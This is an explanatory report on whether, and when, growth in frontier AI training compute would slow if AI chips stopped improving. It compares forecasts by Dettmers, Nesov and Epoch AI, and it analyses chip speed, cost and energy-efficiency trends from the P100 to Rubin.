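# When frontier training compute would stop growing so fast if AI chips stopped improving

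## The one-to-two-year estimate and the terms it uses

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Training compute for frontier models, meaning those among the largest by training compute when they came out, has been growing by a factor of four to five a year, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a database of such estimates. Across AI models since 2010, Epoch AI puts the growth at 4.4 times a year and attributes most of it to higher spending and some of it to better hardware. If the hardware stopped getting better, nearly all the growth would have to come from higher spending, which at some point could not sustain it. Estimates of when that would happen give similar dates, but the dates mean quite different things.

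Tim Dettmers (2025), a researcher who spent years making models run on less hardware, gives the shortest estimate. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, a blog essay of 10 December, he wrote that there are "maybe one, maybe two more years of scaling left". The essay is mainly an argument against the idea of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do everything people can, but the estimate is based on its passages about chips.

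Dettmers is an assistant professor at Carnegie Mellon University and a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, according to Schmidt Sciences' *Tim Dettmers*. He wrote bitsandbytes, a popular software library for running models in less memory. He writes in *Research Interests* that his PhD work centred on quantization, which means storing and multiplying a model's numbers in fewer bits. In a later post, *My Journey Towards Coding Agents* (2026), he says that Nvidia's Blackwell chips implement his quantization findings in hardware, and that he left the field in August 2024 partly because its returns were diminishing. He can therefore draw on his own measurements when he writes about number formats, but he has no such advantage in judging how much longer companies can keep building bigger clusters.

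### How Dettmers reaches his deadline

Dettmers begins with memory. A processor has to fetch data and then combine it, and smaller transistors help far more with the combining. He writes that the resources needed to fetch data grow with the square of the distance. His example is the cache, a small store of memory next to a processor's computing cores. Chips have several levels of cache, all made with the same technology, and the bigger levels are slower because they are further away. As transistors shrink, computing needs fewer resources relative to memory, and memory comes to take up nearly all the area of the chip. He says a manufacturer could easily put 10 exaFLOP/s (ten billion billion operations a second) on one chip, but the speed would be useless because memory could not deliver the numbers in time.

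He also gives a general rule that linear progress needs exponential resources, meaning that each further step of the same size takes several times the resources of the last. He illustrates the rule mostly with physics, where colliders have become ever more expensive, and does not measure it for chips.

Dettmers argues that GPUs, the processors used for most AI training, reached their best performance per cost around 2018, and that everything added since has been a one-off feature. He lists, in order, 16-bit numbers, Tensor Cores (circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once), high-bandwidth memory (stacked memory beside the processor that feeds it data quickly), the TMA (a unit that moves blocks of data so the computing cores don't have to), 8-bit numbers and 4-bit numbers. A designer can halve the bits from 16 to 8 only once. Citing his own paper on the subject, he argues that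 after 4 bits only trade-offs remain, in which a chip either saves memory but computes less efficiently, or computes faster but uses more memory.

Two points weaken this claim. The paper Dettmers cites is about inference, the running of a finished model, and a format that suits inference may not yet be used for training. He also still expects better high-bandwidth memory and new ways of packaging chips that improve "yield/cost". A chip that costs less at the same speed has better performance per cost, so his "no longer improve meaningfully" cannot quite mean no improvement at all.

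Having ruled out further gains from the single chip, he looks for them in the rack (a cabinet of linked chips) and the data centre. He expects those gains to run out in "maybe 2026, maybe 2027", the first date he gives. His main example, which is chiefly a problem in serving users, is moving key-value caches, the intermediate results that a language model stores while it generates an answer.

The last step uses scaling laws, the observation that a model improves by roughly equal steps each time its developer multiplies the training compute by the same factor. Dettmers argues that developers could do this with roughly linear increases in cost while GPUs improved exponentially, but that the cost now grows exponentially. On this argument, further improvements will "become physically infeasible" in one or two years.

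He gives no calculation for the figure. He doesn't estimate how large training runs are now, how fast they are growing, or what size would be too large, and he doesn't say which physical resource would run short. His argument is about cost, and rising costs stop a developer only when the money runs out, which could be soon or years away. He may have applied the 2026 or 2027 date he gives for rack-level gains to scaling as a whole, since the two windows coincide, but he never says so. It is also unclear what would end, because "scaling" in the essay sometimes means the growth of compute and sometimes the improvement of models, as when he complains that the scaling improvements of 2025 were unimpressive. As a forecast of training compute, then, the one or two years are an expert's hunch. His claim that chips have stalled has better support, and someone could accept it and still reject the date.

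Dettmers repeated the chip claim in January 2026 on a podcast episode with Dan Fu, *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026). Fu leads the team at the AI cloud company Together AI that writes kernels, the low-level programs that run on the chips. He had already replied to the essay in writing. According to the summary in Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), Fu agrees that the constraints are real but thinks that developers waste most of the hardware they have, and he expects further gains, including some from training in 4-bit numbers.

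### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Some months before Dettmers, Vladimir Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* (2025), published on the forum LessWrong, also forecast that scaling would slow down within a few years. Nesov estimates that the computing power of the largest training systems was on course to rise about 160-fold between 2022 and 2026, or 3.55 times a year, and that developers could achieve this only by spending much more on each new system. When they can no longer raise the budget, growth drops to the rate at which a fixed budget buys more computing (here called the hardware-efficiency pace), which he takes to be about 1.4 times a year. At that pace, the 2,000-fold increase he projects for 2022 to 2028 would take another 22 years to repeat.

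Nesov's claim holds only if AI has not become a transformative commercial success by then. He ties it to calendar years, 2027 to 2029, so the date of his post (it was up by 1 May 2025) does not shift the window. He also assumes that hardware keeps improving. Combining his arithmetic with Dettmers's premise that chips stall gives a result that is, in one respect, more pessimistic than either man's own forecast, because with stalled chips and a flat budget the hardware-efficiency pace is 1.0 and training compute stops growing through better hardware. But that combination does not bring the date forward to 2026 or 2027 unless the budget also stops rising by then.

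A forecast by Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho also uses the figure "1-2 years" but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from Dettmers's. *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* appeared on 5 September 2025 in Epoch AI's newsletter *Gradient Updates*, whose posts don't necessarily represent Epoch AI's views. The forecast covers a developer's whole stock of computing, including the chips that serve users and run experiments as well as those that train the next model. Edelman and Ho expect that stock to grow more slowly because lead times will lengthen. The lead time is the wait between deciding to build computing capacity and having it in use, and their best guess is that every tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to it.

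Edelman and Ho give the one-to-two-year estimate as an exception to this slowdown. They write that training compute may keep growing 5x a year for that long even while the stock slows, because developers can give training a larger share of their chips. Counted from the date of the post, that window runs from September 2026 to September 2027, while Dettmers's runs from December 2026 to December 2027. The overlap does not mean that the two estimates agree, because Edelman and Ho estimate how long fast growth can last despite a bottleneck, and they do not assume that chips have stalled or that growth will end when the window closes. Once the training share can't rise any further, training compute has to slow towards the growth rate of the stock, which they put at about 2.2x a year for OpenAI.

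A third "1-2 years" estimate concerns the growth of reinforcement learning, and it isn't about chips either. Reinforcement learning is the stage in which a model learns by trying tasks and receiving a score. In early 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic said they could not sustain its growth for more than one to two years. It had started from a small base and was growing much faster than training as a whole, so it would soon reach the limits of the labs' computing.

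### The arithmetic of a training run

The training compute of a run is the product of four numbers:

training compute = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds of training

FLOP is a total number of operations, and FLOP/s is the number of operations per second. Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that a training run achieves. It is below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another.

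Nesov gives figures for the systems behind Grok 3 and GPT-4.5, two of the largest models of early 2025. Each had around 100,000 H100s, Nvidia's main AI chip before Blackwell. One H100 has a peak of about 1e15 FLOP/s (a 1 with fifteen zeros), so 100,000 of them have a peak of about 1e20. Nesov assumes 40% utilisation and three and a half months of training, which is about 9.2 million seconds. Multiplying 1e20 by 0.4 and by 9.2 million gives 3.7e26 FLOP. Nesov writes "about 3e26", and the difference is smaller than the uncertainty in his inputs.

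Utilisation is the least certain of these inputs. Edelman and Ho use 30% in a worked example, and Fu says in Together AI's summary that leading runs often get only about 20%. At 20%, the same 100,000 chips would produce 1.8e26 FLOP, half of what Nesov assumes. How much this difference matters depends on how fast compute is growing. Compute that grows 4.4 times a year doubles in under six months, but at 1.4 times a year doubling takes about two years, so small errors in the inputs cause large errors in the date once growth has slowed.

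Dettmers's point about memory also enters the formula through utilisation. If designers add arithmetic units that memory cannot supply with data fast enough, peak FLOP/s rises but utilisation falls, and their product barely changes. Fu thinks better software could raise the same low utilisation figures. Both could be partly right, since chips wait partly because of physical limits and partly because of poor scheduling, and we can't tell from an average of 20% how much each contributes.

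A chip's peak speed depends on the number format, or precision, which is the number of bits that represent each number. Nesov's figures are for a 16-bit format. In an 8-bit format the chips run about twice as fast with less accuracy, so, as he notes, the same systems could have done about twice as many operations. Two correct estimates of the same run can therefore differ by a factor of two if they assume different formats.

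"Chip" is also ambiguous, since it can mean a die or a package. A die is one piece of processed silicon. A package joins one or more dies with their memory, and Nvidia sells it as one chip. The H100 has one computing die, while Blackwell has two in a package, with a peak that Nesov gives as 2.5e15 FLOP/s. From the H100 to Blackwell, performance rose 2.5-fold per package but only by a quarter per die. Nesov puts the cost, including networking, buildings and everything else, at about $45,000 for each H100 and $55,000 for each Blackwell package. Price-performance, the FLOP/s that a dollar buys, therefore roughly doubled. Comparisons of price-performance over many years use inflation-adjusted dollars.

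Experienced people mix these measures up. In the comments on a shorter version of the forecast in *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, a reader objected to Nesov's price-performance figure by citing a trend of 1.35 times a year. Nesov replied that 1.35 was the growth in speed per GPU and that the trend per dollar was 1.4. The two rates are close, so the mistake is easy to miss, but they may not stay close. If Nvidia cut its profit margin, for instance, price-performance would jump while the speed of a chip stayed the same.

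When a developer is limited by electricity rather than money, the hardware-efficiency pace is the growth rate of energy efficiency, measured in FLOP/s per watt. This is because a site with a fixed power supply can add computing capacity only by getting more operations per second from each watt.

The formula includes only the chips used for the training run, and a developer owns or rents many more. The training share is the fraction of a developer's computing that goes to its main training run. Edelman and Ho expect this share to rise, which would let a training run grow faster than the developer's stock of chips for a time.

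### What a dated estimate has to assume

Anyone who wants to put a year on the slowdown has to settle the following, most of which Dettmers leaves open.

- What is slowing, and how much counts. Growth might stop, or fall to the hardware-efficiency pace, or merely dip from 5 times a year to 3, and these could happen years apart.
- The size of the largest training run on a stated day, in a stated number format.
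- How fast hardware still improves, per dollar or per watt according to which is scarce. A complete stall is 1.0 times a year. Even then, developers would go on replacing older chips with the best existing ones for a while; Fu makes the related point that current models come from old hardware.
- How far spending on one developer's systems can rise, and what revenue or investor confidence that depends on.
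- How many chips the factories can make and how much power is available, with the lead times for adding more of either.
- How long a run can usefully last. Epoch AI finds that training times have grown about 1.4 times a year since 2020 and argues that runs beyond roughly nine months stop making economic sense, a limit that the trend reaches around 2027.
- How high the training share and utilisation are today and how much higher they could go.

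## Splitting compute growth into its factors

Training compute is the product of several factors, so its yearly growth multiplier is the product of theirs. If a developer uses twice as many chips next year and each chip is 1.5 times as fast, the run uses three times as much compute, provided nothing else changes. Setting the stalled factor's multiplier to 1.0 and multiplying again gives an estimate of what a chip stall would do. However, there are several correct ways to divide the same total into factors, and "chips stop improving" removes a different amount of growth from each.

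### Chip speed, chip numbers and run length

Epoch AI splits the growth into three physical factors: the speed of each chip, the number of chips in a training run and the length of the run. It looked at frontier models from 2018 onwards, counting a model as frontier if it was in the top ten when released. For each factor, it fitted a straight line to the logarithm over time, and the slope gives the yearly growth rate. It then randomly resampled the models 500 times, with repeats allowed, and refitted the lines each time. The spread of the results shows how much the growth rates depend on which models are in the data.

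| Growth per year | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of each chip | 1.36 | 1.41 | 1.48 |
| Number of chips | 1.50 | 1.69 | 1.91 |
| Length of the run | 1.37 | 1.53 | 1.71 |
| Training compute, estimated directly | 3.74 | 4.17 | 4.62 |

The three medians multiply to only 3.6, while the direct estimate is about 4.2, because some data are missing. Developers may disclose which chips they used but not how long the run took, or the reverse, so each of the three lines is fitted to a somewhat different set of models. Epoch AI also took only the models for which it had all three numbers, multiplied the numbers for each model, and fitted one line to the products. This gave growth of 4.27 times a year, and the difference from the direct estimate was not statistically significant.

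Utilisation, which the split leaves out, is not needed to explain the gap, because the models with complete data reach 4.27 without it. Epoch AI has utilisation figures for only 22 of the models. Among those, utilisation grew by a factor of about 1.1 a year, which would raise 3.6 to 4.0.

If chip speed stopped improving while chip numbers and run length kept growing at the same rates, training compute would grow about 2.6 times a year (1.69 × 1.53). Dividing the direct total of 4.17 by the 1.41 from chip speed gives about 3.0, because this includes growth left unassigned to any factor because the data are patchy. The lower figure is more cautious. If run length also stopped growing, as it eventually must, growth in chip numbers would raise compute by only 1.69 times a year.

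Shares of growth add up only in logarithms. The logarithm of 1.41 is 27% of the sum of the three logarithms, so chip speed accounts for about a quarter of the growth, chip numbers for about 40%, and run length for about a third. In the physical split, compute would therefore still grow fast if chip speed stopped improving completely.

These shares vary somewhat with the models and years included. Among the five largest models instead of the ten largest, the share due to the number of chips rises to 48%. If the data start in 2017 instead of 2018, chip speed grows 1.6 times a year instead of 1.4, which would make its share about a third if the other two factors kept their rates. The growth rate for run length seems the least reliable of the three, because an earlier Epoch AI estimate, for a wider set of notable models, had training times growing only 1.2 times a year. At that rate, compute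 would grow 2.0 times a year instead of 2.6 if chip speed stalled.

The 1.41 figure describes the chips developers trained on, not the newest ones on sale, so it would reflect a stall in chip improvement only after a delay.

### Spending and what a dollar buys

The financial split divides compute growth into two factors, spending and price-performance. Nesov's forecast uses this split. It has computing power growing by a factor of 3.55 a year and price-performance by a factor of 1.4, which implies that spending grows by a factor of about 2.5 a year.

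Newer figures fit the same pattern. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that training costs grow by a factor of 3.5 a year, and that chip performance per dollar has grown by a factor of 1.49 a year since 2023. Their product is 5.2, close to the recorded factor of 5 a year for the training compute of frontier language models. The match is partly luck, because the compute trend starts in 2020 and the performance-per-dollar trend starts in 2023.

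In the physical split, a stall means that chips stop getting faster, while in the financial split it means that price-performance stops improving. Price-performance could still improve after chip speed stalled, because if the same chip became cheaper, a fixed budget would buy more of them. This would appear as growth in chip numbers in the physical split and as better price-performance in the financial split. The compute of a developer with a fixed budget would go from growing 1.4 times a year to not growing only if price-performance stalled.

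The table covers the cases in both splits. The doubling time in months is 12 × ln 2 divided by the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor. For spending, the table uses the yearly growth factor of 2.4 given below in the discussion of past costs.

| What happens | Growth per year | Doubling time | Time to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Physical split** | | | |
| Recorded trend, estimated directly | 4.2 | 6 months | 1.6 years |
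| Recorded trend, product of the three factors | 3.6 | 6 months | 1.8 years |
| Chip speed stops | 2.6 | 9 months | 2.4 years |
| Run length stops | 2.4 | 10 months | 2.7 years |
| Chip speed and run length stop | 1.7 | 16 months | 4.4 years |
| Chip numbers and run length stop | 1.4 | 24 months | 6.7 years |
| **Financial split** | | | |
| Spending keeps rising, price-performance stops | 2.4 | 10 months | 2.6 years |
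| Spending flat, price-performance keeps rising | 1.4 | 25 months | 6.8 years |
| Spending flat, price-performance stops | 1.0 | never | never |

"Flat spending" can mean that each training run costs the same as the last, as the bottom row of the table assumes. A longer run then has to use fewer chips, so lengthening runs adds no compute. Flat spending can also mean that the developer stops buying bigger clusters. The developer could still run the same cluster for longer, and with stalled chips, longer runs would increase its training compute 1.5 times a year until they reached the longest useful length.

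### Chip area and factory output

A commenter under *Slowdown After 2028* objected that the financial split mixes technology with prices, since Nvidia's profit margin, for example, would probably shrink if customers stopped raising their budgets. He proposed a split by supply instead:

training compute = FLOP/s per unit of chip area × chip area produced worldwide × share of it used in the run × training time

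He estimated that over the next three years the first three factors (all but training time) would grow 1.35x, 1.65x and 1.5x a year. Together they give compute growth of about 3.3x a year, close to Nesov's 3.55x. Without the 1.35x from better chips, growth would be about 2.5x a year.

In the supply split, a stall would mean that chips stopped getting faster per square millimetre of silicon. This is a stricter test of improvement than speed per chip. Epoch AI's split counts all of Blackwell's 2.5-fold gain over the H100 as chip speed. If the dies are of similar size, the supply split counts most of that gain as extra chip area, because Blackwell has a second die that factories have to make. Chips can therefore seem to have more than doubled in speed under Epoch AI's split but hardly improved under the supply split.

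Some of the growth in the supply split is temporary, because the share of the world's chips that goes into one training run cannot exceed 100%. The growth factor for that share must eventually fall to 1.0. The commenter also expected growth in AI chip output to slow once AI chips had used up the spare capacity at the most advanced factories. After that, he guessed yearly growth factors of 1.3 for production and 1.2 for chip improvement, or 1.56 combined. Nesov's estimate with a flat budget is 1.4 times a year.

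The disagreement was small and came from the assumption that budgets would stay flat. Nesov estimated that cutting out avoidable margins would save at most about 60% of a system's cost, and only once, which would take less than three years off the 22 years of slow growth he projected. He accepted that budgets would probably drift upwards over the decades, and with spending growing 1.1 times a year, his split gives compute growth of about 1.54 times a year.

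Another commenter raised a problem with all three splits. Setting one factor to 1.0 and leaving the others alone assumes that the factors are independent, but chip designers pay for research out of what their customers spend. If spending on chips levels off, research budgets may too, and chips may then improve more slowly. Nesov replied that his 1.4 was an anchor taken from the historical trend and that the slowdown would be worse if the trend failed. Neither measured how strong the effect is. If it is strong, the situation in the table's row with flat spending and improving chips would not last long.

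### Whether scaling used to cost only linearly more

Dettmers's deadline depends on the claim that costs grew roughly linearly until GPUs stopped improving and exponentially afterward. Costs could have grown linearly only if better chips had supplied nearly all the growth in compute, but in Epoch AI's split they supply about a quarter.

Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, estimated what it cost to train 41 models released between October 2015 and the end of 2023, each among the ten largest of its time. They started from the purchase price of the chips, servers and networking, calculated how much value this hardware lost during each run as better hardware came out, and added the cost of electricity. On this measure, the cost of a frontier training run has grown by a factor of 2.4 per year since 2016, with a 90% confidence interval of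 2.0 to 2.9.

Cottier and colleagues also estimated costs from cloud rental prices. These costs are about twice as high on average but grow at nearly the same rate, by a factor of 2.5 a year. The full purchase cost of the hardware also grows by a factor of 2.5 a year, which is what Nesov's figures imply for spending on training systems. Google does not sell its TPU chips, so Cottier and colleagues had to estimate their cost. Without the models trained on TPUs, the growth rises to a factor of about 3 a year.

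None of these cost trends is close to linear. A cost that grows 2.4 times a year is about 460 times as high after seven years. If it rose every year by the same amount as in the first, it would be about 11 times as high. Even at the bottom of the confidence interval, it would be 128 times as high. The estimates have weaknesses, since they rely on public information and leave out data centre buildings, but the error would have to grow enormously over time for the true growth to be linear.

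The two splits are also roughly consistent with each other. In Epoch AI's data, the number of chips multiplied by the length of a run grew 2.6 times a year. The cost of a run should grow at about that rate if the price of an hour on one chip stays the same. Cottier and colleagues found that cost grew 2.4 times a year, although the two sets of models cover different years.

Dettmers may mean the period before 2018, when he thinks performance per cost peaked, but training costs were already multiplying then. The cost data go back to 2016, and frontier compute was growing faster before 2018 than after it, according to Epoch AI, so chips would have had even more growth to cancel out. Early training runs were cheap enough that few people would have noticed their costs growing exponentially.

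Costs were already growing exponentially before any stall in chip improvement, and a stall would make them grow faster. To keep compute growing 4.2-fold a year, a developer has to triple its spending each year if compute per dollar improves 1.4-fold a year. If compute per dollar stops improving, spending has to grow the full 4.2-fold. After three years, the first developer would be spending 27 times as much as at the start, and the second 74 times as much. A stall would therefore bring any limit on money closer, but developers were already approaching that limit.

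On the other hand, a stall would make a training run look much cheaper than it does today under the method of Cottier and colleagues, which assumes that hardware loses value only because newer hardware is better. If new chips were no better, old ones would keep their value until they broke or wore out, and their owners could spread the purchase price over more years of training. The purchase cost is therefore the better guide in this case. The two measures already differ widely for GPT-4, OpenAI's largest model of 2023. Its training hardware cost about $800 million to buy, while the part of that value used up by the run, plus energy, came to $40 million.

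### Whether slower chips would matter much

Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues took the view furthest from Dettmers's in their interim report, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024). They accepted that GPU progress might slow this decade as transistors approach physical limits, but judged that this would have "only a limited impact on scaling" because developers had scaled mainly by using more GPUs rather than better ones. They compared hardware improvement of roughly 30% a year with growth in training compute of about 4 times a year since 2010.

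The comparison is fair, but it leaves out a further gain of 10 to 100 times from Tensor Cores and lower-precision number formats, which they mention in the same passage. Spread over the fourteen years from 2010 to 2024, this gain would raise the hardware improvement from 1.3 to between 1.5 and 1.8 times a year, and its share of the growth in compute from about a fifth to between 30% and 43%. Dettmers thinks these one-off gains are used up. If he is right, a stall removes more growth than the 30% a year suggests, though more than half of the growth would still have come from other sources.

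What counts as "limited" also depends on how far ahead one looks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that existing growth rates imply runs 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's by 2030, seven years after that model's release. Chip speed growing 1.41 times a year would account for a factor of 11 over those seven years. If chip speed had stayed at its 2023 level, the same growth in chip numbers and run length would lead to runs about 900 times as large as GPT-4's. Developers could make up the difference with 11 times as many chips, if manufacturers could produce that many and developers could pay for them.

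The judgement has changed in form since 2024. The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), kept the reasoning, with hardware improving 1.35 times a year per dollar while compute grew 4 times a year, and concluded that investment in more chips had been the main driver. Its passage on chip supply says the challenges of producing and improving AI chips "can likely be overcome", and the 2026 edition keeps this wording. The passage is mostly about how long factories take to build, component shortages and the share of the world's chips that one company can obtain. It no longer includes the sentence about slower GPUs, so it would be wrong to cite the 2026 edition as repeating that forecast.

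According to both editions, the chip supply can support current growth until 2030 if investment is sustained. The 2026 edition, which now puts growth in training compute at 5 times a year, says it is unknown whether investment will continue at similar levels and warns that growth would slow substantially without it. The historical shares would then no longer be a good guide, because chip speed supplied about a quarter of the growth during years in which developers kept raising their budgets. Once a developer can no longer raise its budget or lengthen its runs, better price-performance has to supply nearly all the remaining growth. A stall in chip improvement would then end growth of 1.4 times a year, rather than slow growth from 4.2 times a year to about 2.6.

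## Judging whether chips have stopped improving

Whether chips have stopped improving depends on what the developer is short of. Each shortage has its own measure, such as performance per dollar for money and performance per watt for power. A new chip can be twice as fast as the last one and still not help a developer short of either, if it costs twice as much and draws twice the power.

- FLOP/s per package goes straight into the formula for training compute. It tells a developer how much faster a cluster with a fixed number of chips would get.
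- FLOP/s per die leaves out any gain that comes from putting more silicon in the package. It matters most when factories can't make enough dies.
- FLOP/s per dollar gives what a fixed budget buys. Dettmers's claim is about this measure.
- FLOP/s per watt gives what a site with a fixed power supply can run.
- FLOP/s per rack gives the speed of a group of chips with very fast links between them. It bears on utilisation, because chips in different racks wait longer for one another.
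- Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes a chip's memory can deliver each second. It isn't in the formula, but too little of it lowers utilisation.

All of these comparisons need to use the same number format for older and newer chips. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) studied Nvidia's datacentre chips from the mid-2000s to 2025 in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* They criticise "Huang's law", a well-known claim about the pace of GPU progress, for comparing 16-bit speeds on older chips with 4-bit speeds on newer ones, which nearly doubles the apparent rate of progress.

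Careful sources mix number formats too. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* reports that the H100 cost six times as much as the P100, Nvidia's main AI chip of 2016, but does seventeen times as much computation per dollar. Those figures imply that the H100 is about 100 times as fast. At 16 bits it is about 47 times as fast, so the comparison seems to use the H100's 8-bit speed. With both chips at 16 bits, the gain per dollar is about eightfold.

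### From the P100 to Rubin

The step from the H100 to Blackwell shows how far the measures can differ. In the figures given earlier from *Slowdown After 2028*, peak speed at 16 bits rose by a factor of 2.5 per package but only 1.25 per die. The all-in cost of 1e15 FLOP/s fell from $45,000 on the H100 to $22,000 on Blackwell ($55,000 divided by 2.5). Price-performance doubled in the two years between the systems, growing by a factor of about 1.43 a year.

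The result is sensitive to the H100's cost. In a reply to a commenter, Nesov recalculated that cost from a reference design, with $33,800 per chip for servers, about $10,000 for networking and $5,000 for land, buildings, power and cooling. The total of about $49,000 raises the yearly gain to 1.49 times.

His speeds are consistent with other specifications. Nvidia gives 4e15 FLOP/s at 16 bits for Rubin, which succeeded Blackwell and began shipping in August 2026. Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin*, an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, put this at about 1.6 times the speed of the GB200, which implies 2.5e15 FLOP/s for the GB200. That is the version of Blackwell Nesov uses. The B200, a version for ordinary servers, is a little slower. *To Store or To Regenerate?* (2026), a study of the cost of storing AI-generated content, puts it at 0.44 joules per trillion operations,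 or 2.3e15 FLOP/s at 1,000 watts.

The table extends the comparison in both directions. The figures for the three oldest chips come from *AI Compute Architecture and Evolution Trends* (2025), and the H100's efficiency comes from Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024). All speeds are peak 16-bit speeds, in trillions of FLOP/s.

| Chip | Year | Per package | Computing dies | Per die | Per watt |
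|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P100 | 2016 | 21 | 1 | 21 | 0.07 |
| V100 | 2017 | 125 | 1 | 125 | 0.36 |
| A100 | 2020 | 312 | 1 | 312 | 0.78 |
| H100 | 2022 | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1.4 |
| Blackwell | 2024 | 2,500 | 2 | 1,250 | 2.1–2.3 |
| Rubin | 2026 | 4,000 | 2 | 2,000 | 1.7–2.2 |

Growth in speed per package has hardly slowed. Speed rose eightfold from the V100 to the H100, or 1.5 times a year, and fourfold from the H100 to Rubin, or 1.4 times a year. Growth per die slowed more, from 1.5 to 1.2 times a year, and even 1.2 may overstate Rubin's improvement. Chu and colleagues report that Nvidia moved Rubin's circuits for communicating with other chips onto separate small dies, which frees space on the two big ones for arithmetic. Rubin also has 60% more transistors than Blackwell, about the same as its gain in 16-bit speed, so speed per transistor barely changed.

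Rubin looks much better in the smaller 8-bit and 4-bit formats, where it is about 3.5 times as fast as the GB200. Chu and colleagues attribute the 4-bit gain to 1.4 times as many core units, a clock 1.25 times as fast, and Tensor Cores twice as wide. Nvidia widened the Tensor Cores only for 8-bit and 4-bit numbers because it believed most training would move to those formats.

A developer who already trains in 8 bits gets 3.5 times the speed by moving from a Blackwell package to a Rubin package, and one who stays at 16 bits gets 1.6 times. Moving from 16 bits on Blackwell to 8 bits on Rubin gives seven times the speed, but a factor of two comes from the change of format and won't be repeated.

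Google's chips have improved in a similar way. The TPU v7 reaches 2,300 trillion FLOP/s at 16 bits, five times as much as the TPU v5p, and Google now also joins several dies in a package.

Studies with more chips disagree about the long-run rate, mostly because they treat Tensor Cores differently. Rahman, in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, finds that 16-bit speed grew 36% a year and counts the gains from Tensor Cores separately. Del Sozzo and colleagues include Tensor Cores in the trend and find that speed doubled every 1.43 years, which is 62% a year. Their figure is better for training runs, which use Tensor Cores. But the V100, the first chip with Tensor Cores, was six times as fast as the previous year's P100, and that single jump probably raises the fitted rate.

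### Performance per watt

Energy efficiency at 16 bits rose fivefold in one year from the P100 to the V100, then rose steadily by a factor of about 1.3 a year from the V100 to the B200. *To Store or To Regenerate?* reports that energy per operation fell 31% a year, which is equivalent to efficiency rising by a factor of 1.45 a year, but that trend starts with the P100 and so includes the fivefold jump.

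Epoch AI's overview gives a growth rate of about 40% a year for the energy efficiency of leading chips. The overview draws on a database of more than 180 accelerators. Epoch AI's *Machine learning hardware* describes these as chips that developers used to train notable models or that manufacturers clearly built for that purpose, with specifications from their datasheets. The overview also says that efficiency doubles about every 2.7 years, but that is growth of only 29% a year, and at 40% it would double in about two years. In the overview's example, the B200 does roughly three times as much per watt as the A100 of four years earlier, which is growth of about 32% a year. For recent chips at 16 bits, an annual growth factor of 1.3 therefore seems safer than 1.4.

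With Rubin, this growth seems to have stopped, at least at 16 bits. Chu and colleagues report that the chip can draw up to 2,300 watts, and that Nvidia also offers a more efficient 1,800-watt setting. The GB200 draws up to 1,200 watts, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026). At 2,300 watts, Rubin does fewer 16-bit operations per watt than Blackwell. At 1,800 watts, it would do slightly more per watt than the GB200 if it kept its full speed, but it would probably run a little slower.

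In 8 bits, the same calculation gives Rubin a gain of 1.8 times at the higher setting and at most 2.3 times at the lower. For a developer with a fixed power supply, replacing Blackwell with Rubin would therefore roughly double training compute in 8 bits but add almost nothing in 16 bits. This is the best evidence for Dettmers's side in any of the measurements, though the chip was not yet on sale when he wrote.

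### Whether performance per dollar peaked in 2018

Dettmers's claim that performance per cost peaked around 2018, when Nvidia's newest datacentre chip was the V100, is wrong if taken literally. Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* prices the H100 at $26,000 in 2025 and finds that the GB200 does 1.76 times as much per dollar, so 1e15 FLOP/s on a GB200 costs about $14,800. The V100 has an eighth of that speed, so it would have had to cost about $1,850 to match the GB200's performance per dollar. That is a third of what Nvidia charged for the slower P100.

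Dettmers's list of one-off features doesn't fit his date for the peak either. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, high-bandwidth memory and hardware for 16-bit numbers reached Nvidia's datacentre chips in 2016 and Tensor Cores in 2017, so half of the features he places after the peak came before it. Of the other three, 8-bit and 4-bit numbers cannot raise a chip's speed at 16 bits, and the TMA moves data, so it helps utilisation more than peak speed. Yet peak speed at 16 bits rose twentyfold from the V100 to Blackwell. Most of that increase must have come from ordinary sources such as more transistors, bigger Tensor Cores and a second die.

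The claim still has some support. On Epoch AI's prices, 16-bit performance per dollar rose about tenfold in the four years from the P100 to the A100, but only about 2.7-fold in the four years from the A100 to the GB200, a fall from 1.8 to 1.3 times a year. When Epoch AI introduced its hardware database, it put the growth in raw operations per second at only about 20% a year, with Tensor Cores and smaller number formats supplying the rest. The data do show growth slowing from an exceptionally fast rate around the time Dettmers names, but growth continued. Nobody can date the slowdown precisely, because a major chip comes out only every two or three years.

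### The latest trend in price-performance

The most recent measurement covers chips bought from the first quarter of 2023 to the last quarter of 2025. For each quarter, Epoch AI added up the performance of all the chips sold, across 24 types, and divided it by what buyers paid in constant 2025 dollars. It then fitted an exponential trend to the twelve quarters and found that performance per dollar grew 49% a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%.

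Performance per dollar grew very unevenly. It rose 6% a year until mid-2024, while nearly everyone was buying H100s, then roughly doubled in a year as Blackwell took over. Someone who looked only at the first half would have concluded that chips had stopped improving. The average is also less certain than the interval suggests, because it depends on one change of generation, and resampling twelve quarters can't show whether the next generation will bring a similar jump.

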